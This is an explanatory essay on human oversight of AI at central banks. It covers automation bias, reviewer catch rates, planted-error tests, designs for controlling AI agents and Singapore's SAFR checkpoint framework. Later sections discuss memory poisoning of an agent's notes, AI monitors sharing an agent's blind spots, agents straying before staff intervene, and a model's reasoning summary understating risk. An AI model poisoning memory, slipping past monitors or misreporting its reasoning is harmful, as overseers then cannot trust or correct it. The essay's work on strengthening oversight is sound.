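Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. Ines makes an error of commission if she accepts the false statement that Harbour's board approved a higher lending limit. She makes an error of omission if she never looks for the risk officer's objection because the summary does not mention it. People defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The design of the screen and the user's accountability also seem to affect the bias, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

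*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool too much, is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. Reviewers can also trust a tool too little, often because of earlier false alarms. In Chanda's study, physicians were initially wrong and the AI was right in 171 cases, and the physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of them.

A fluent draft can also pull a reviewer's judgement towards it. An editor given two well-organised pages tends to improve the sentences and leave the selection of facts alone. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people who tested AI systems for faults, and they often accepted AI assessments and draft reports with little change. They were not financial auditors, but their review of draft reports is similar to the editor's task. Reviewers are not always influenced in this way. In *An LLM chatbot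 to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's material wrote clinical notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not receive it, so they had probably not copied it.

Evidence that time pressure makes reviewers worse at catching AI errors is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people skipped checks more often when their minds were busy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer in 38 of them (about 7%). Time pressure left that rate unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. The experiment compared simple averages without a formal statistical test, so it could have missed a real change in the rate.

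The slowest mechanism is loss of skill. A supervisor learns what belongs in a summary of board papers by reading many sets of them. If new staff read only summaries, after some years nobody on the team may be able to tell what a summary has left out. Staff may not notice that they lack this skill, because fluent help can make people feel strongly that they understand while they learn very little, as *Trusting the Tool* reports. According to a London School of Economics article on generative AI and skills, the gap between felt and real ability shows only when somebody needs the skill. This worry is plausible but has little direct evidence so far. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not cover long-term effects such as whether people keep their skills.

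### What happens to 200 errors

Suppose a central bank's tool writes 10,000 summaries a year and 200 of them (2%) contain a material error. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors removes 120 and leaves 80. If a second reviewer also catches 60% of errors, and is just as likely to catch those the first reviewer missed as any others, she removes 48 of the 80 and leaves 32.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 50 of the 200 errors are omissions that nobody can see from the summary and its page references, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the other 150. Each still catches 120, or 60% of the total, so the first reviewer's catch rate is the same as before.

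| Number of reviewers | Errors left if reviewers are independent | Errors left if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 56 |
| 3 | 13 | 51 |

If all three reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the third adds almost nothing. It would be better for one of them to read some of the original papers without the summary, since she could then find what the summary omits.

Comparing the reviewers' lists would not reveal the omissions. If two people review all the summaries separately and each finds 120 errors, 96 of which are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 120 × 120 / 96 = 150. The central bank would conclude that there are 150 errors and that its reviewers found 144 of them, but neither figure would include the 50 omissions.

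Excessive distrust of the AI can undo much of the benefit of review. If the first reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 sound summaries, she adds 98 errors. Reviewing all 10,000 summaries would then reduce the number of errors only from 200 to 178.

Rotating reviewers could help by breaking up shared habits, but there seems to be no good experiment on rotation for AI output. Rotation would also lose some expertise. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, and a supervisor who has followed Harbour for five years will notice things a newcomer cannot. A sensible compromise would be to keep the expert as first reviewer and rotate the second, who should not see whether the first approved the summary.

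### Own view first, then the sources

Reviewers can also write down their own view before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can defer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. But all of Chanda's physicians recorded their own answer first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much recording an answer first helped.

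Whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may also matter less than it seems. In the 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion first or second. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 health-care studies in which people who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in a sequence of hand-offs. A reviewer's own written view is therefore probably most useful if the reviewer has to compare it with the AI's and explain the differences.

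For a forecast, this takes a few minutes. For 400 pages of board papers, it takes up nearly all the time the summary was meant to save, so Ines could do it only for a random sample. For the rest, she could list the topics she expects to find, such as the lending limit, and search the papers for any the summary leaves out.

Checking against sources takes less effort, and it works best when verifying an answer is much easier than producing one. In Chanda's experiment, the citations helped indicate whether the AI was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a hurried reader may find the right topic and number on the cited page of Harbour's papers and overlook that the board only "noted" the proposal. Ines should therefore look for the exact words that would make the sentence true. A central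 bank can also record how often reviewers open the sources. In the Federal Reserve study, the analysts opened the original documents for 24% of the easy questions and just under 40% of the harder ones.

### What does a low override rate mean?

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to measure, because software can count the changes, but it mixes up the quality of the tool with the attention of the reviewer:

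override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs with an error, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of error-free outputs that they change. If f is zero, these two departments have the same override rate.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 200 | 400 |
| Share caught | 60% | 30% |
| Overrides | 120 (1.2%) | 120 (1.2%) |
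| Errors left | 80 | 280 |

Department B's tool errs twice as often and its reviewers catch half the share of errors, so a manager who looks only at overrides will see no difference between the departments. A falling override rate may mean that the supplier has improved the model, or that reviewers have stopped reading after a few hundred sound summaries.

The central bank can distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors. It puts, say, 100 summaries with known errors among each department's real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If Department A catches 60 and Department B catches 30, dividing each department's overrides of real summaries by its catch rate gives an estimate of the errors in those summaries, which is 120 / 0.6 = 200 for A and 120 / 0.3 = 400 for B. A second person should first check that the overrides were justified, because needless changes would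 inflate both estimates.

The estimate is rough. Reviewers caught 60 of the 100 planted errors, but their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so Department A could have between about 170 and 240 errors. If they had caught 12 of only 20 planted errors, the range would be about 150 to 310. A department could use such estimates to see that something is badly wrong, but not to rank individual supervisors.

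The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Reviewers will catch a misspelled bank name far more often than a missing objection, so a test full of spelling mistakes would overstate how well they catch real errors. The test should therefore include some summaries with an important point deleted. These would also reveal omissions that reviewers miss and therefore leave off their own lists.

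Research on regulation supports testing whether human reviewers catch AI errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which might record that an overseer has been trained and has a stop button, with studies that observe whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. No central bank appears to have published its override rates or the results of such a test.

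A central bank that plants errors to test its reviewers should tell staff that it does so, but not where the errors are, and should use the results to improve the process rather than to punish people. Some reviewers will read more carefully because they know about the test. The measured catch rate will therefore be higher than the rate when no errors are planted, but the extra care is useful while the test lasts. Somebody must keep a list of every planted error and remove any that reviewers miss before a colleague relies on one in a letter to a bank.

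## Can people still approve each step when AI agents do the work?

A reviewer can check a summary because it arrives as one finished document. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it produces anything for a person to read, and some of those actions, such as sending an e-mail, take effect immediately.

Suppose Ines's central bank replaces the summarising tool with an agent that carries out the whole quarterly review of a bank. The agent searches the files, selects figures, picks similar banks for comparison, asks the bank for any missing annex and drafts a report. Each review takes 40 actions, and the central bank reviews 50 banks, so approving every step would require people to check 2,000 actions a quarter. At two minutes each, this would take about 67 hours, much of it spent on trivial steps like opening a file.

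### Forty steps and one report

If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About a third of the reviews would contain an error, even though the agent looks reliable at any single step. This is a rough estimate, because some errors are harmless and agents sometimes fix their own mistakes. But one early error can also spoil every later step, as when an agent fetches statistics for the wrong year.

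Approving each step reduces these errors only as far as the approver pays attention.

| Share of errors the approver catches at each step | Reviews with no error left |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 96% |

Reviewers in experiments often missed errors even when they had far fewer outputs to check, so someone who clicks through 2,000 requests may be closer to 20% than to 90%.

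Ines would also struggle to judge many steps in isolation. At step 12, the agent might ask to compare Harbour Bank with six other lenders. The request looks harmless, and she can't tell how much it matters until step 40, when the report concludes that Harbour's commercial-property lending is in line with that of similar banks. Harbour might have been an outlier if the agent had chosen six different lenders. Ines could check every figure against its source, find them all correct, and still miss the mistake, which was in the choice of lenders.

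It would help if the agent first had to present a plan listing the lenders, the period and the data it will use. Ines could approve or change the plan in ten minutes, which would probably prevent more errors than approving forty separate actions.

### How soon do central banks expect agents?

The BIS bulletin *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (April 2025) set out two scenarios for central-bank staff. "AI copilots" help people do their existing work, and central banks were already using them daily. "AI agents" automate specific tasks and can replace human roles. According to the bulletin, agents could transform workflows "in the next decade", and human oversight would remain essential.

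Agents have arrived early in that period. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June that financial firms already use them for fraud detection and customer service. At least one central bank uses an agent to review supervised firms. The bulletin may still be right about the larger change, because these uses do not show that agents have transformed central banks' work. But a central bank that waited until the 2030s to write its rules for agents would be too late.

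Benford, the Bank of England's former data chief, said in May 2025 that where the Bank allows agents to act on its behalf, "we are at least changing the position of humans in the loop". He added that staff can now build agents for their own workflows, and that the Bank must be able to manage the resulting systems both individually and across the organisation. Managing them across the organisation is harder. One team's agent might flag a bank as risky, and another team's agent might treat the flag as a finding and put it in a briefing, even if each team approves of what its own agent did.

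*Responsible AI in Banking*, a conference account by the consultancy Grant Thornton, reports that speakers at the ECB discussed continuing investment in agents to improve productivity and knowledge retrieval. They also stressed that supervisory decisions remain with human experts. Searching for documents is a fairly safe first job for an agent, but its choice of what to retrieve also influences what the experts know.

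### An AI cash manager

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could manage money in a real-time gross settlement system. These systems, often run by central banks, let banks settle large payments with one another individually and immediately. Each bank needs enough money available to make its payments, known as liquidity. It can get liquidity from the central bank by pledging assets, which is costly, or wait for incoming payments, which delays its own.

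The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a commercial bank's cash manager. They described each situation in a few sentences, gave the model no training for the task, and ran each prompt ten times, using a new session each time.

| Situation | The model's usual decision | Runs with that decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
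| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send the $1 and hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Liquidity costs 1.5%. A $5 payment is due, then probably an urgent $10 payment, with a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the two periods | Obtain $5 at the start | 8 of 10 |

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that such models could automate routine cash management with a human in the loop. The results are promising, but the last column measures only the model's consistency.

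In the second situation, sending the $2 payment would have been at least as sensible as sending the $1. With either choice, the bank can make the urgent payment only if the expected $2 arrives. Otherwise it falls $1 or $2 short, depending on which payment it sent. The model made the same choice nine times, though the researchers acknowledge that it was not fully optimal.

The first situation raises a different doubt. When the researchers lowered the chance of the urgent payment to 0.1%, the model still delayed the small payments in seven runs out of ten. Let c be the cost of delaying one ordinary dollar, u the cost of delaying one urgent dollar, and p the chance of the urgent payment. Holding back $2 to protect a $10 payment is worthwhile if:

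p × 10 × u > 2 × c

At p = 0.1%, holding back payments makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than 200 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. The prompt included no costs, so the answer isn't strictly wrong. But if every bank's agent held back payments because of a one-in-a-thousand risk, the banks would all be waiting for one another's money.

In the third situation, the decision was reasonable but the reasoning was weak. A summary of the reasoning gave a 0.00045 probability of needing to borrow because both incoming payments failed. But one failure would be enough to leave the bank short when the urgent payment came. If the events are independent, the chance of a shortfall is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is 40 times higher. A manager who approved the $5 without reading further would not know that the model had underestimated the risk.

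The researchers then gave the task to ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened an online form and answered the multiple-choice questions by itself. In some questions, a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million suddenly ordered several transfers of $50 million. The agent tended to ask for human intervention. This is encouraging, but the questions described the unusual pattern and offered verifying or flagging the transfers as possible answers. In live use, the agent would have to notice the pattern among thousands of ordinary payments.

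No money moved in any of these tests. They used only one agent, so they could not show how several would react to each other, and the researchers supplied probabilities that a real cash manager has to estimate. Ten identical answers are also weak evidence of reliability, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are consistent with an agent that answers differently in up to 26% of runs. Newer models may score better on the same prompts, but that would leave most of these gaps. A central bank could learn more by running an agent alongside its human cash managers for some months, without letting it send anything, and comparing their decisions on both quiet and chaotic days.

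### Should people review outputs or take responsibility for the process?

In June 2026, the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought financial firms should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI in it.

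In the same month, the FSB published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposing voluntary practices from which financial firms can choose. It lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken control, and recommends matching oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the report's warning that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight", because they may stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene.

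One bank described by the FSB is an example of responsibility for a process. Its system monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent looks for new patterns and proposes rules to detect them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though other causes may have contributed.

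The analysts could never approve 80 million signals, but they can study a few rules carefully. Each approval then matters much more, because one badly written rule could block thousands of legitimate payments. The bank can test a proposed rule on past payments first, which it could not do for a single decision about a new customer.

According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB accepts that people cannot continuously monitor every decision an agent makes, and suggests that AI could do some of the monitoring. An AI monitor can keep up with the agent, but it may make the same mistakes, since two systems built on the same language model may misread the same sentence in the same way. A simple program that checks amounts and recipients would fail for different reasons.

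There is still a good case for approving some acts one at a time. Suppose the agent e-mails Harbour's capital figures to a rival bank. The central bank can discipline the official responsible for the process, but the rival has still read the figures. Disciplining her wouldn't reverse a settled payment either. Responsibility for a process gives an official a reason to prevent errors, but only a gate before the act can stop a particular error.

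Legal rights are another reason for people to approve individual decisions. Even if agents never made mistakes, the ECB's governing bodies would still have to adopt its supervisory decisions. And a candidate rejected for a bank's board can't know that anybody considered her case just because the overall process is well run.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because an official who is responsible for the whole process can still require approval for the few acts that nobody can undo. The regulators' criticism is persuasive against a firm that puts a person at the end of a process and assumes she will catch everything. The three officials who cleared the false letter to Harbour were relied on in this way.

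Each approval also takes staff time away from the others. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan works for a technology supplier, and the figure covers only one kind of work, but requiring fewer approvals does leave more time for each. If only 60 of the 2,000 actions in Ines's department needed approval, staff could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in 20 hours instead of 67.

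### Four ways to control an agent

| Design | What people do | Where it works best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | Clear every action before it takes effect | A few serious or irreversible acts | Too many requests turn approval into clicking |
| Limits set in advance | Decide what the agent may do, and up to what amount | Frequent actions with clear boundaries | A permitted action can still be wrong |
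| Sampling after the event | Check some completed tasks from start to finish | Work that staff can correct later | Rare errors escape, and the harm comes first |
| Authority to stop | Watch the agent and halt it if necessary | Sudden faults with visible signs | People notice too late |

Sampling finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. If a third of the agent's reviews contain an error, a careful check of five randomly chosen reviews has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% do, the chance is about 10%. The authority to stop an agent is less useful the longer a fault goes unnoticed. An agent that takes ten actions a minute will take 300 in half an hour. Stopping it can also leave work half-finished, for example when only some banks have received a data request, so the central bank needs a record of what the agent had already done.

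In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that combines several of these designs. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The framework is for financial firms, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

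SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Fintech News Singapore describes four components:

1. An identity for each agent shows which agent is acting and what authority it has.
2. A controls repository holds the rules and limits that apply to it.
3. A "disposition engine" compares each proposed action with those rules. It lets the action proceed, lets it proceed with a flag for monitoring, sends it to a person, or rejects it.
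4. An audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, in a form that reveals tampering.

Supporters of SAFR argue that there is no realistic alternative. Akka, which sells software for agents, quotes the paper as saying that volume and speed make "traditional per-action oversight operationally impossible". This is convincing for a card company but less so for a supervisor whose agent takes 2,000 actions a quarter. People could approve every one of those actions, though it would be a poor use of their time.

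In a response to the FSB's consultation, Erik P also favours checks at the moment of action. He compares them to a cash machine's check of a card and PIN before it pays out $200, while the banks settle the debt days later. Such a check can confirm only that the customer may withdraw the money, not that the withdrawal is wise. SAFR's engine could likewise stop an agent from writing to the wrong bank, but it would let through a false sentence in a report the agent was allowed to write.

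Limits must also cover combinations of actions. An agent that may send up to $1 million without approval could send ten payments of $900,000, so it also needs a daily limit. Ramasamy S, in *Response to Consultation*, another reply to the FSB, worries about risks that build up when one agent hands work to the next. Stephen T, in *Response to Consultation*, lists memory poisoning among the risks the FSB identifies. Memory poisoning means planting false information in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. If someone changed Harbour's contact address in those notes in March, an e-mail that Ines approves in June might go to a stranger, and the request would look normal to her.

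### What could a central bank borrow from Singapore?

The four outcomes would suit a central bank well, but with different thresholds. A payment firm can require approval above a certain amount of money, but a letter to a bank involves no such amount, so a central bank would have to sort actions by confidentiality, legal effect and whether staff can reverse them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar approach in its national framework for agents, released in January 2026. IMDA says organisations should consider how reversible an agent's actions are and limit its access to tools and systems. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) adds that, under the framework, organisations should also define significant checkpoints for human approval.

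For the agent that reviews Harbour, the rules might look like this:

| Proposed action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search Harbour's files | Proceeds | Nothing leaves the central bank, and nothing changes |
| Save working notes for Ines | Proceeds with a flag | She can correct them before anyone else sees them |
| Add a report to the team's file | Ines approves | Colleagues may copy an error |
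| E-mail Harbour to ask for an annex | Ines approves | Nobody can recall the e-mail, and it reveals what supervisors are looking at |
| Change Harbour's rating or issue an order | Rejected | These decisions belong to people, who can use the agent's draft |

A central bank would also have to choose where to put the checkpoint. According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can either have the agent produce a record before each action or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer for confidential work because it doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions. But the gateway only works if the agent has no other way to reach those systems, so the central bank should store the passwords in the gateway and not share them with the agent.

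Finally, somebody independent must check the rules. MAS can question a commercial bank about how it controls its agents, but a central bank usually has no outside supervisor for its own agents. Its internal auditors could instruct a test copy of the agent to send Harbour's figures to a rival and to change Harbour's rating, then see whether the gateway blocks both.
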